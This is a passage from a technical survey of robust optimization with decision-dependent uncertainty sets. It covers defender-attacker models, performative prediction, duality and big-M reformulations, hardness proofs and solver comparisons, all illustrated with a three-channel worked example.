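They measured each decision's loss on fresh data drawn from the distribution that the decision produces. They also measured postdecision disappointment, which is the loss on fresh data minus the loss the model predicted. For example, a defender who plans for average damage of 5.0 and suffers 5.8 has a disappointment of 0.8. Some disappointment is normal because optimization favours decisions whose losses the model underestimates.

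Decision-dependent sets reduced disappointment by up to 65% in the retail problem. They reduced the cost on fresh data by up to 11% on average in the retail problem and by up to 7% in the facility problem, although the models predicted higher costs than those with fixed sets. Most of the retail gain came from modelling how prices change average demand, and letting prices affect the spread of demand too added little. In the facility problem, the gain could shrink when wide limits on the spread of demand pushed both models towards the same cautious plan.

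The decision-dependent models took 2 to 25 times as long to solve as the fixed versions in the retail problem, and 2 to 12 times as long in the facility problem. The facility range understates the difference because it compares the same decomposition method on both versions. On the largest facility problems, that method took about two hours with a decision-dependent set, while a standard solver finished the fixed version in about 70 seconds.

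The benefits are also close to a best case, because Rahimian and Mehrotra generated the test data with the decision-dependent model's own formulas for how demand responds. In the facility problem, they made remote sites more attractive to customers, because otherwise both models would tend to pick the same sites. The study is good evidence that ignoring a known response leads to much worse decisions. It does not test what happens when the modeller guesses the response wrongly, which is the more likely situation with attackers.

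### Models that shift their own data

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the performative risk as

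$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

A performatively optimal model minimizes this risk, taking into account how the data will respond. In practice, organizations more often retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

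Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's influence. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ and pays the squared error. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$, so

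$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and converges to about 0.267. The optimal value is 0.4. When $X = 1$, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 76.7%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model is biased, predicting 90% when the true probability is 80%, but its expected squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because its more extreme prediction makes the coin itself more predictable.

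So a stable model can be accurate under the conditions its own use has created, even when a different model would have led to better conditions. The same gap appeared in Goktas and Greenwald's example, where a defender who took the attacker's latest response as given missed the benefit of shrinking the attacker's options. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people adapt strategically to a classifier, the performative optimum is the leader's solution to the Stackelberg game.

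Retraining converges if the data do not respond too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues call $D$ $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance. They also require the loss to curve upwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and its slope to change by at most $\beta$ per unit change in the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the process converges to a unique stable point whenever

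$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Every stable point also lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining can alternate forever between two extremes, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Even when retraining converges, the optimum is harder to find than a stable point, because the performative risk can be concave and minimizing it requires knowing how the data would change under models that nobody has deployed.

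Retraining can also cycle in the three-channel example. Suppose all the attackers want money, and each round the defender hardens whichever channel would have reduced the last round's damage most. The defender first hardens B. The attackers move most of their effort to C, so the defender hardens C instead, which reopens B. The damage alternates between 4 and 8 and no stable point exists, although keeping B hardened would hold the damage at 4.

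Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a similar procedure in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* to choose bases for military equipment. The adversary shifts its targeting after seeing the placement, the planner re-optimizes, and these steps repeat until the placement stops changing. They call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the planner treats the adversary's latest targeting as fixed in each round, so the result is a stable point and may not be the best placement to commit to.

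The sensitivity condition replaces a model of what people want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) calls this the main difference from other research on strategic behaviour, which starts from people's utilities. The condition suits a crowd better than a single attacker. Suppose that attackers differ in how much larger their payoff is from B than from C, with the differences spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each reduction of 0.1 in B's payoff then moves another 5% of the attackers to C. A single attacker with a difference of 1 stays with B until the total reduction reaches 1, then switches entirely to C.

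### Distributionally robust versions

Since 2024 several papers have added ambiguity sets to performative prediction. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrain against the worst distribution near the one the previous decision produced. The ambiguity set stays fixed within each round, so each round is a convex problem that standard software can solve. They prove that the method converges to a robust stable point, and in a test on strategic classification it converged faster and did better on new data than ordinary retraining. However, a defender who treats the set as given in every round never chooses a decision in order to shrink the set, which is much of the reason for making the set decision-dependent.

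Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, aim for the optimum instead. Their concern is that the modeller's account of $D(\theta)$ is wrong, so they guard against every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\rho$ from it. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. The worst expected loss then has a dual with a single extra variable:

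$$\inf_{\mu > 0}\ \Big\{ \mu \log \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell(\theta,Z)/\mu}\big] + \mu\rho \Big\}.$$

In the toy example, the loss is $\theta z$, where $z$ is normally distributed with a mean that depends on $\theta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Robustness adds a penalty of $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}\,|\theta|$ to the expected loss. If the mean is $\theta + 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 1/8$, the ordinary optimum is $\theta = -0.5$ and the robust one is $\theta = -0.25$. Compared with the ordinary optimum, the robust choice has an expected loss that is 0.0625 higher if the model is right and 0.0625 lower in the worst case.

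Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let both the centre and the size of the ambiguity set depend on the model. Instead of a radius, they use a penalty for moving probability away from the observed data, and the penalty can depend on $\theta$. Their retraining method converges if a contraction factor is below 1. Part of that factor remains even if the data do not respond to the model, because each round reuses the worst-case data points computed for the previous model.

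Wang and colleagues tested the method on credit-scoring data, with simulated applicants who adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. After deployment, the robust methods were less accurate than ordinary training when applicants did not react, but more accurate at every positive level of reaction tested. However, the simulated applicants all shift their features in proportion to the classifier's weights, a smooth response that is ideal for the theory. Attackers who search for a gap in a filter and then all exploit it would be a harder test.

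### What an average can hide

The main drawback of using expected losses is that a rare but very harmful attack can have almost no effect on the average. Suppose that under one defence a typical attack does damage of 5, and one in 10,000 does damage of 1,000. The average is about 5.1. A second defence cuts the typical damage to 4 but makes the severe attack five times as likely, so the average is about 4.5. Minimizing the average therefore selects the second defence. That is the right choice if damage simply adds up, but not if one severe attack would ruin the defender.

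The data may not contain the severe attack. If it occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. Only some types of ambiguity set can make up for this. A Kullback–Leibler ball with a radius of 0.01 can raise the probability of a known severe attack from 0.01% to about 0.38%. But if the nominal distribution gives the attack a probability of zero, so does every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius.

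A Wasserstein ball can move probability to unseen attacks, provided the modeller includes them among the possible outcomes. But if $\xi$ is the damage, a ball of radius 0.1 can raise the average damage by at most 0.1. The severe attack therefore gets a probability of only about one in 10,000, which gives the defender little reason to prevent it.

A defender with both concerns can minimize the average while keeping the worst case over $U(x)$ below a limit. In the three-channel example, a limit of 9 rules out hardening B. The defender hardens A instead, and the average rises from at most 5.0, if a fifth of the attackers give up, to as much as 8.12. The defender accepts this increase of 3.12 per attacker to rule out a single attack that it could not survive.

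## Solving the model when the set is continuous

A worst-case constraint must hold for every $u$ in $U(x)$, and when the unknown quantities vary continuously, there are infinitely many values of $u$ to check. In linear problems, duality replaces this infinite list with a few extra variables. If the set is fixed, the result is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. A decision-dependent set introduces products of two variables, which make the model hard to solve.

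### From "for all" to "there exist"

Let the loss be $h^\top x + y^\top u$, where $h$ holds the costs of the defender's measures and $y$ holds the damage per unit of each unknown quantity. In the three-channel example, $y$ is fixed at (10, 8, 3). In the road network it is part of the decision, because only links on the chosen route can cause delay. The leader makes $t$ as small as possible subject to

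$$h^\top x + y^\top u \le t \quad \text{for all } u \text{ with } D u \le d + \Delta x .$$

Only $y^\top u$ depends on $u$, so the constraint holds for every $u$ if it holds for the largest value of $y^\top u$:

$$h^\top x + \max_u \{\, y^\top u : D u \le d + \Delta x \,\} \le t .$$

For a given $x$, the inner maximum is a linear program. Its dual has one multiplier $\pi_j$ for each limit on the attacker:

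$$\min_\pi \{\, \pi^\top (d + \Delta x) : D^\top \pi = y,\ \pi \ge 0 \,\}.$$

By strong duality, the two optimal values are equal as long as $U(x)$ is nonempty and the maximum is finite. The minimum is small enough exactly when some permitted $\pi$ gives a small enough value, so the leader can drop the inner minimization and choose $\pi$ along with $x$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x \in X,\,y,\,t,\,\pi \ge 0}\quad & t \\
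\text{s.t.}\quad & h^\top x + \pi^\top d + \pi^\top \Delta x \le t, \qquad D^\top \pi = y .
\end{aligned}
$$

The new term, $\pi^\top \Delta x$, is a product of multipliers and decisions. When the set is fixed, $\Delta$ is zero and everything stays linear, as Lefebvre and colleagues note for what they call the classic robust reformulation. In *Robust Optimization for Decision-making under Endogenous Uncertainty*, Lappas and Gounaris (2017) derive the corresponding model for sets in which a decision can also change how the unknown quantities are related. If the decision changes $D$ itself, products also appear in the constraint $D^\top \pi = y$.

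In the three-channel example, let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on the total attack and $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ the multipliers on the caps. The dual is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\lambda,\mu \ge 0}\quad & \lambda + \sum_i \mu_i (1 - 0.8 x_i) \\
\text{s.t.}\quad & \lambda + \mu_A \ge 10, \quad \lambda + \mu_B \ge 8, \quad \lambda + \mu_C \ge 3 .
\end{aligned}
$$

If the defender hardens A, the best multipliers are 8 on the total and 2 on A's cap, which give 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, the same worst case as before. Anyone can check this figure without solving the model. Multiplying the limit on the total by 8 and A's cap by 2, then adding them, gives $10u_A + 8u_B + 8u_C \le 8.4$. The damage, $10u_A + 8u_B + 3u_C$, never exceeds the left-hand side, so it is at most 8.4.

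Each multiplier is the extra damage the attacker could do if its constraint were loosened by one unit. One more unit of total attack would go to B and do 8 more damage. One more unit of room on A would let the attacker move a unit there from B and do 2 more damage. The product term is −0.8 × 2 × 1 = −1.6, which is the whole benefit of hardening A.

The requirement that $U(x)$ is nonempty is easy to break by accident. Suppose two measures each take 0.8 off A's cap. If the model adds their effects, the cap falls to −0.6 when the defender uses both, and no attack can satisfy both that cap and $u_A \ge 0$. The minimization can then increase $\mu_A$ without limit and drive the computed damage towards minus infinity. Chen, Sun and Yang (2022), in *Robust Optimization with Continuous Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, rule this out by assumption, arguing that a decision should not be able to eliminate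 the uncertainty. A modeller should check that no permitted combination of measures pushes a cap below zero.

### Why the defender's problem is not convex

The maximum of a linear program is a concave function of its right-hand side. If one set of limits is halfway between two others, the attacker can use the average of the worst attacks under those two, so the worst case is at least the average of their worst cases. Since $x$ enters through the right-hand side, the defender is minimizing a function that is concave in $x$. The worst case is convex in $y$ because it is a maximum of linear functions. With a fixed set, only this convex part remains, which is why ordinary robust linear programs are easy.

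The concave function for the three-channel example is short enough to write down. If the caps are $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$, each between 0 and 1, the worst-case damage is

$$\min\{\,10,\ \ 8 + 2k_A,\ \ 3 + 7k_A + 5k_B,\ \ 10k_A + 8k_B + 3k_C\,\}.$$

The four terms come from setting $\lambda$ to 10, 8, 3 and 0. Each term is an upper bound on the damage, and the smallest equals the damage.

Concavity means defences can have increasing returns. Suppose one measure hardens A and B together to any degree $s$ between 0 and 1, so that both caps are $1 - 0.8s$. The worst-case damage is the smaller of $10 - 1.6s$ and $15 - 9.6s$. The first 62.5% of the effort reduces the damage by only 1, because the attacker can still redirect to B whatever it cannot use on A. The remaining 37.5% reduces it by 3.6. If the measure costs $3s$, the total of damage and cost rises from 10 to 10.875 and then falls to 8.4.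 A defender who stops because a little hardening raises the total will miss the best decision, which is full hardening.

A concave function on a region with flat sides has a minimum at a corner. So if each measure can take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others and at a proportional cost, some optimal decision uses every measure either fully or not at all. This may not hold if spending has diminishing returns, as in some of Ley and colleagues' models. Even when it does, $n$ measures give $2^n$ corners, and the defender may have to search a large share of them.

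### The proof of NP-completeness

Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem is NP-complete by showing that it can encode 3-satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic. An instance of 3-satisfiability is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", where a term is a variable or its negation. The task is to choose values for the variables that make every clause true.

Each clause has an unknown quantity $\xi_i$ that is at most 1 and at least as large as each of the clause's three terms. The term "$x_j$" counts as $x_j$, and "not $x_j$" counts as $1 - x_j$. The leader chooses each $x_j$ between 0 and 1 to maximize the sum of the $\xi_i$, while the adversary tries to minimize it. The adversary can lower each $\xi_i$ only to the largest of its clause's three terms, so the worst-case sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause contains a term equal to 1. If some variables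 are fractional in that case, no clause depends on them, and they can be set to either 0 or 1.

Take these three clauses:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$
- not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$
- not $x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$

The choice (1, 0, 0) makes all three true, so the worst-case sum is 3. So does (0, 1, 1). Halfway between them, at (½, ½, ½), every term equals ½ and the sum is only 1.5. The choice (1, 1, 0) leaves the second clause false and gives 2. A method that works by averaging good solutions would fail badly here. (Nohadani and Sharma print only clauses with two plain variables and one negation, which setting every variable to 1 would satisfy, but the construction works for any pattern of negations.)

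This proof uses lower limits on what the adversary may do, which are unusual in models of attackers. Chen, Sun and Yang give a proof that needs only upper limits. They cap an unknown quantity at both $x$ and $1 - x$, so the adversary can raise it only to the smaller of the two, which is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The adversary therefore penalizes every fractional choice, which lets a problem with continuous decisions represent one with yes-or-no decisions. They use this to encode the task of dividing a list of numbers into triples with equal sums, which proves that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. Unless P equals NP, no method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in both the problem's size and the precision required.

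Both proofs construct awkward cases with many limits or many competing losses. A model with a dozen safeguards and a single attack budget is usually not hard, and neither proof implies that it is.

### Linearizing yes-or-no decisions

A defender with ten yes-or-no measures can solve the attacker's linear program for all 1,024 combinations and pick the best. With 30 measures there are about a billion combinations, so a mixed-integer linear program is the better option. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) lets only yes-or-no decisions alter the set so that the final model is a mixed-integer linear program.

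The standard method replaces each product $\pi x$ with a new variable $w$ and forces $w$ to take the right value:

$$0 \le w \le M x, \qquad \pi - M(1 - x) \le w \le \pi .$$

Here $M$ is an upper bound on the useful values of $\pi$. If $x = 0$, the first condition makes $w$ zero. If $x = 1$, the second makes $w$ equal to $\pi$. This is called big-M linearization. McCormick envelopes generalize it by bounding the product of any two variables using the lowest and highest value of each. If $\pi$ ranges from 0 to $M$ and $x$ from 0 to 1, the McCormick inequalities are the four above. They force $w$ to equal $\pi x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, but can allow other values when $x$ is in between.

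Half of these conditions are often unnecessary. In the three-channel example, $w$ enters the damage with a coefficient of −0.8, so the minimization always makes $w$ as large as possible, and the lower limits on $w$ are redundant. Nohadani and Sharma call the version without the redundant half the modified big-M formulation. They state it for decisions that loosen the attacker's limits and extend it to protective measures by replacing $x$ with $1 - x$.

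They also derive a different formulation for sets with reducible upper bounds, in which protection lowers the cap on item $i$ from $v_i + r_i$ to $v_i$. They split each attack into a part $\zeta_i$ that remains possible after protection and a part $\xi_i$ that protection is meant to stop. Instead of forbidding the second part, they charge the attacker a penalty for it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\xi,\zeta}\quad & \sum_i y_i \zeta_i + \sum_i (y_i - \bar\pi_i x_i)\,\xi_i \\
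\text{s.t.}\quad & D(\xi + \zeta) \le d, \quad 0 \le \zeta_i \le v_i, \quad 0 \le \xi_i \le r_i .
\end{aligned}
$$

The set is now fixed and the decision appears only in the objective, much as in the fixed-set description of the road network. If the penalty $\bar\pi_i$ is at least as large as the multiplier on item $i$'s cap, the attacker gains nothing from the forbidden part, and the worst case is the same as in the original model for every yes-or-no decision. The dual contains no products:

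$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\lambda,\sigma,\rho \ge 0}\quad & d^\top \lambda + v^\top \sigma + r^\top \rho \\
\text{s.t.}\quad & D^\top \lambda + \sigma \ge y, \qquad D^\top \lambda + \rho_{\phantom{i}} \ge y - \bar\pi \circ x ,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\circ$ is again the entry-by-entry product. For a constraint with $n$ uncertain items, this takes $2n + 1$ linear conditions, not counting the requirements that variables be nonnegative. Standard big-M takes $4n + 1$, and the modified version also takes $2n + 1$. The approach extends to sets with curved limits, such as ellipsoids, under a mild condition on their interiors.

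The new worst-case function is convex in $x$ and $y$, although the original is concave in $x$. The two are guaranteed to agree only at yes-or-no decisions. In between, the convex version may be lower than the original but never higher. When the penalty is 10 and A is half hardened, it gives damage of 8.4, while the true figure is 9.2. It is therefore unsuitable for modelling partial measures.

Nohadani and Sharma timed the three formulations on random road networks of 50 to 300 nodes, with 100 networks of each size. Protecting a link cost 1 and lowered its cap from 1 to 0.8, and the total budget was 2. All three formulations gave the same solutions. Median solution time rose with network size for all three, and the gap between standard big-M and the two faster formulations widened. Modified big-M had a lower median time than the penalty formulation, though the two were comparable over much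 of the range. Because the penalty formulation is convex, it can be solved by adding constraints only as needed, but in this application that method converged slowly and needed many constraints.

The modified big-M formulation is a sensible first choice because it was the fastest in this test and works for any linear set whose limits all move in a suitable direction. However, the test covered only one type of problem, with one budget and one strength of protection.

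Measures with several settings, such as a filter with five levels of strictness, fit the same framework. Nohadani and Sharma count $(n+1)s$ yes-or-no variables for $n$ decisions with $s$ possible values each. Ten five-level measures therefore need 55 variables instead of 10, and the number of constraints also rises quickly.

### How large to make M

Nohadani and Sharma prove that if $D$ and $y$ have no negative entries, the multiplier on an item's cap need not exceed $y_i$, the damage per unit on that item. This is because raising the cap by one unit allows at most one more unit of attack on that item and does not make room for attacks elsewhere. The limits in the three-channel example are therefore 10, 8 and 3.

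The condition on $D$ matters when one attack makes another possible. Suppose that an attacker can use B only as much as it has already used A, so that $u_B - u_A \le 0$. This constraint has a negative coefficient. If the limit on the total is not binding, raising A's cap by one unit allows one more unit of attack on each channel, so the multiplier on A's cap is 18. Setting $M$ to 10 would then give the wrong answer.

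A value of $M$ that is too small removes valid multipliers and overstates the damage. With $M = 1$ in the original example, the multiplier on A can't reach its correct value of 2, and the computed damage with A hardened is 9.2 instead of 8.4. A defender who must keep damage below 9 would wrongly conclude that no single measure is enough. If hardening costs 1, the model's solution is to do nothing, for a total of 10, although hardening A would give a true total of 9.4. In a more extreme case, no multipliers satisfy the constraints. *A mixed-integer approximation of robust optimization problems with mixed-integer adjustments* (2023) notes that a large enough bound on the multipliers doesn't change the dual's answer, but one that is too small can make the paired maximization unbounded, so the loss appears infinite.

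A value of $M$ that is too large gives the right answer in principle but slows the search. Solvers first let each $x_i$ take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the best achievable damage, and then split the problem into cases until the bound meets the best solution found. With $M = 100$, setting $x_A = 0.10$, $x_B = 0.08$ and $x_C = 0.03$ fully hardens all three channels in the relaxed model, using only 21% of an allowance meant for one channel. The starting bound is then 4.2, half the true optimum of 8.4. With the limits of 10, 8 and 3 it is about 6.27, which leaves the solver a smaller gap to close.

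*Exact and Approximate Schemes for Robust Optimization Problems* (2022) reports the same weakness in problems where the decision-maker pays for information. It gives an example in which the McCormick inequalities barely restrict the products at fractional decisions. It then computes tighter bounds on the multipliers, which can greatly speed up the search.

An extremely large $M$ can also give a false result. Solvers accept a value as a whole number if it is close enough to one, often within about 0.00001. If $M$ is a million, $x_A = 0.00001$ permits $w_A$ to be as large as 10. The solver can then report A as unhardened while subtracting the full benefit of hardening it. This error is more dangerous than the one caused by a small $M$ because it makes the defender look safer. One can check for it by rounding the reported decision and solving the attacker's original linear program again. If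 the damage differs from the model's figure, $M$ is probably wrong.

### When the decision is continuous

Linearization is no longer exact when $x$ can take any value in a range, but some models remain easy to solve. For a budgeted set where damage per unit does not depend on the decision, Chen, Sun and Yang prove that the defender needs to consider only $n + 1$ values of the multiplier on the total, which are zero and the $n$ sizes of the damage per unit. For ten items, that leaves 11 candidates out of at least 29,524 corners of the dual's region. The defender can solve one linear program for each candidate and keep the best result.

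In the three-channel example, this means minimizing each of the four terms in the worst-case formula separately. If the defender can spread one unit of hardening over the channels, the four minima are 10, 8.4, 9.4 and 13, so the best choice is to put it all into A. With two units, and at most one on any channel, the minima are 10, 8.4, 5.4 and 6.6, so the best choice is to harden A and B fully.

The number of linear programs grows quickly if the adversary has several budgets. With ten items in each of six months and a separate budget for each month, there are $11^6$, or about 1.8 million, combinations. The method is polynomial in the number of items only if the numbers of budgets and pieces in the loss function are fixed.

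For general sets, a global solver for bilinear problems can still find a guaranteed optimum. It places a McCormick envelope around each product, solves the relaxed problem for a lower bound, divides the range of a variable, and repeats on each part. If the multiplier and the decision have ranges of width $a$ and $b$, the envelope can differ from the product by up to $ab/4$. With $\mu_A$ between 0 and 10 and $x_A$ between 0 and 1, this maximum error is 2.5, and halving the range of $x_A$ reduces it to 1.25. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

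Chen, Sun and Yang use a method that takes less computation. They fix the decision and compute the best multipliers, then fix the multipliers and compute the best decision, and repeat. Each step is a linear program if there are no whole-number variables. The value never gets worse, and any permitted multipliers give a valid upper bound on the damage, so the defender can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. They tested the method on a company that pays electricity customers to cut their consumption, where the possible shortfall depends on how much each customer has promised. The method found solutions close to the optimum faster than a commercial solver working on the full mixed-integer model.

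The method can also stop at a poor solution. Suppose the defender may harden any number of channels at 0.5 each and starts with A hardened. The multipliers are 8 and 2, and with these fixed the damage is $10 - 1.6x_A$. Hardening B appears to add 0.5 to the total without reducing the damage, so the method stops at a total of 8.9. Hardening both channels would give 6.4. The method mistakenly judges B by its separate effect because it keeps the old multipliers while it considers B. Starting from several decisions helps, and a McCormick lower bound shows how much the solution might still be improved.

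Gradient methods face a similar problem. The multipliers give the slope of the worst case, $h + \Delta^\top \pi$, so each step takes little computation. But following the slope downhill is sure to reach the best decision only if the worst-case loss $V$ is convex, as Goktas and Greenwald assume. With linear limits and damage that is linear in $u$, $V$ is convex when the same multipliers are optimal for every decision, because the worst case is then linear in $x$. Where the optimal multipliers change, the slope can drop abruptly, as in the joint hardening example, where it falls from −1.6 to −9.6. Adding a smooth cost, however steeply it rises, cannot make the function convex at such a point.

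Chen, Sun and Yang describe one useful set in which the multipliers never change. The set requires only that the sum of the unknown quantities lie within some distance of an expected total, where both the distance and the expected total depend on the decision. A unit of each quantity must do the same damage, since otherwise the adversary could make the loss infinite by raising one quantity and lowering another. With continuous decisions, the problem is then a linear program. Requiring equal damage is a severe restriction for a model of attackers, because an attacker who is equally effective everywhere has no reason to switch channels.

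The derivation also extends to some nonlinear losses. If the loss is strongly concave in $u$ and each decision leaves the attacker suitable room to respond, Tsaknakis and colleagues prove that the leader can again choose the multipliers together with the decision. The problem may still be nonconvex, as their earlier example with $x = 2u$ showed, so they look for stationary points, where no small change in the decision helps to first order. A defender using such a method should also test some large changes, especially combinations of measures that look useless individually.

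## Solving the model when attacks are discrete or the defender can act again

The duality method assumes that the attacker can divide its effort as finely as it likes. But many attacks, such as breaking a lock, either succeed completely or fail. For these attacks, the method can overstate the damage and lead the defender to choose the wrong defence.

### Why duality fails for yes-or-no attacks

Suppose that in the three-channel example attacking A and B takes 0.6 of the attacker's effort each, attacking C takes 0.4, and a partial attack achieves nothing. The damage is still 10, 8 and 3, and the total effort is still 1. The attacker can attack C together with A or B, but does not have enough effort to attack both A and B. The defender can remove one channel completely.

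| Removed channel | Worst attack | True damage | Damage from the dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | 13 | 15.33 |
| A | B and C | 11 | 11 |
| B | A and C | 13 | 13 |
| C | A alone | 10 | 15.33 |

The dual gives the damage from an attacker who can carry out fractions of attacks. With C removed, such an attacker would use A in full and two thirds of B. The dual figure never understates the damage, but it leads the defender to remove A and accept damage of 11, when removing C would limit the damage to 10. C does the least harm by itself, but it is the only attack that the attacker can combine with A.

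Duality stays exact in the common case where all attacks take the same effort and protection is complete. The attacker then picks the $\Gamma$ most harmful threats that remain and gains nothing from partial attacks, so the modeller only has to round $\Gamma$ down to a whole number. Checking for this case first is worthwhile because the alternatives are usually much slower.

### Bilevel and quantified solvers

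The bilevel translation still works when the attacker's options are discrete because it does not rely on duality. The defender can solve the translated problem with MibS, an open-source solver for bilevel programs with whole-number variables. MibS first lets the leader propose the follower's response, then checks whether the follower would choose it. If not, the solver excludes the proposal or splits the problem into cases.

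Quantified integer programming expresses the problem as a logical statement that there is a decision $x$ such that, for every attack $u$ in $U(x)$, the constraint holds. The solver Yasol looks for such an $x$, much as a chess program looks for a move that works against every reply. Lefebvre and colleagues tried two versions of the statement that handle products of decisions and attacks differently. One includes the rules for the products in the attacker's constraints, and the other adds a final move in which the defender fills in the products' values.

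The experiments compared the methods on shortest-path, knapsack and portfolio problems. Each test set had 100 instances, ten for each of ten sizes, and each run used one processor core for at most two hours. For the continuous sets, the competitors were the dual reformulation and a bilevel version that also uses duality. For the discrete sets, they were MibS and the two versions for Yasol.

| What the decision changes | Shortest path | Knapsack | Portfolio |
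|---|---|---|---|
| Caps, continuous set | Duality solved 17 more | Duality solved 5 more | Duality solved 24 more |
| Total, continuous set | Both solved all 100 | Bilevel solved 10 more | Duality solved 10 more |
| Caps, discrete set | MibS 95, Yasol 29 and 32 | MibS 36, Yasol 25 and 17 | Neither solver applies |
| Total, discrete set | MibS nearly all, Yasol 82 and 27 | MibS 30 more than Yasol's better version | Neither solver applies |

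The bilevel version for continuous sets contains everything in the dual reformulation, plus the attacker's own variables and constraints and a condition that the two optimal values are equal. A set that caps every item therefore adds many constraints, while a set that limits only the total adds one. Lefebvre and colleagues say this is why the bilevel version did better on sets that limit only the total. Neither MibS nor Yasol can handle the portfolio problem, because its risk constraint is quadratic.

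The discrete problems were far smaller than the continuous ones. With continuous caps, duality solved one shortest-path instance with 275 nodes, and the bilevel version solved none with more than 200. With discrete caps, MibS solved instances with up to 20 nodes, the largest tested, and Yasol solved none with more than 8. Even a 20-node graph gives a bilevel model with 608 variables for each player and 1,217 constraints for the follower.

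These limits come more from the solvers than from the problems. Duality stays exact for the discrete sets with caps. In the 20-node graphs, the follower can stretch 30 of the 304 links, but no route needs more than 19, so it can stretch every unprotected link on any route. The leader's problem is therefore an ordinary shortest-route problem in which each link counts as 1.5 times its length or its length plus 4, the amount added for protecting it, whichever is less. The discrete sets with a variable total are a fairer test because their attacks take different amounts of effort, and MibS did better on those too.

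### Building up a list of attacks

A defence that withstands a few well-chosen attacks often withstands all the others. Column-and-constraint generation finds those attacks one at a time. *Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization* (2023) sets out the steps for fixed uncertainty sets. The method solves a main problem to find the best defence against a list of attacks, then solves an adversarial problem to find the worst attack on that defence and adds it to the list. The main problem gives a lower bound on the minimum worst-case damage because it ignores unlisted attacks. The adversarial problem gives an upper bound because it computes the worst-case damage for a specific defence. The method stops when the bounds meet.

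With a decision-dependent set, a listed attack may become impossible when the defence changes, and the main problem has to allow for that. Lozano and Borrero (2025), in *On solving integer robust optimization problems with integer decision-dependent uncertainty sets*, do so with extra yes-or-no variables that represent how the set depends on the decision. A simpler device works if every part of a possible attack is also possible. Removing A then reduces the attack on A and C to an attack on C alone, so the worst-case damage $\eta$ must satisfy

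$$\eta \ \ge\ 10(1-x_A) + 3(1-x_C).$$

This inequality is called an interdiction cut. In the example, the method needs three rounds:

1. With nothing removed, the worst attack is A and C, which does 13. Its cut is the one above.
2. The main problem removes A and expects damage of 3. The worst attack is now B and C, which does 11 and adds the cut $\eta \ge 8(1-x_B) + 3(1-x_C)$.
3. The main problem removes C and expects damage of 10. The worst attack is A alone, which does exactly 10, so the method stops.

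Interdiction cuts can be wrong if one attack makes another possible. If attack B works only after attack A has succeeded, removing A also stops B, but a cut derived from a plan that uses both would still count B's damage of 8.

Lozano and Borrero's algorithm solved small and medium instances within a few minutes. It also took a few minutes to solve route-planning problems with maintenance decisions and uncertain link failures, on networks with hundreds of nodes and thousands of links. These networks are much larger than the 20-node graphs given to MibS, although the problems differ too much for a direct comparison. Borrero and Lozano (2021) had earlier treated security problems as robust problems with partly discrete uncertainty sets, in *Modeling defender-attacker problems as robust linear programs with mixed-integer uncertainty sets*.

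### Branch-and-cut

Branch-and-cut adds attacks during a single search, whereas column-and-constraint generation solves the main problem again for each new attack. In *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Linear Decision-Dependent Robust Optimization* (March 2026), Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues begin by ignoring the attacker and letting yes-or-no decisions take fractional values. The solver splits the problem into cases until it reaches a whole-number decision, then computes the worst attack on it. If the decision fails under that attack, the solver adds a cut or splits the problem again. The search keeps only the defender's variables and the worst-case damage, while a general bilevel solver also carries the attacker's variables throughout.

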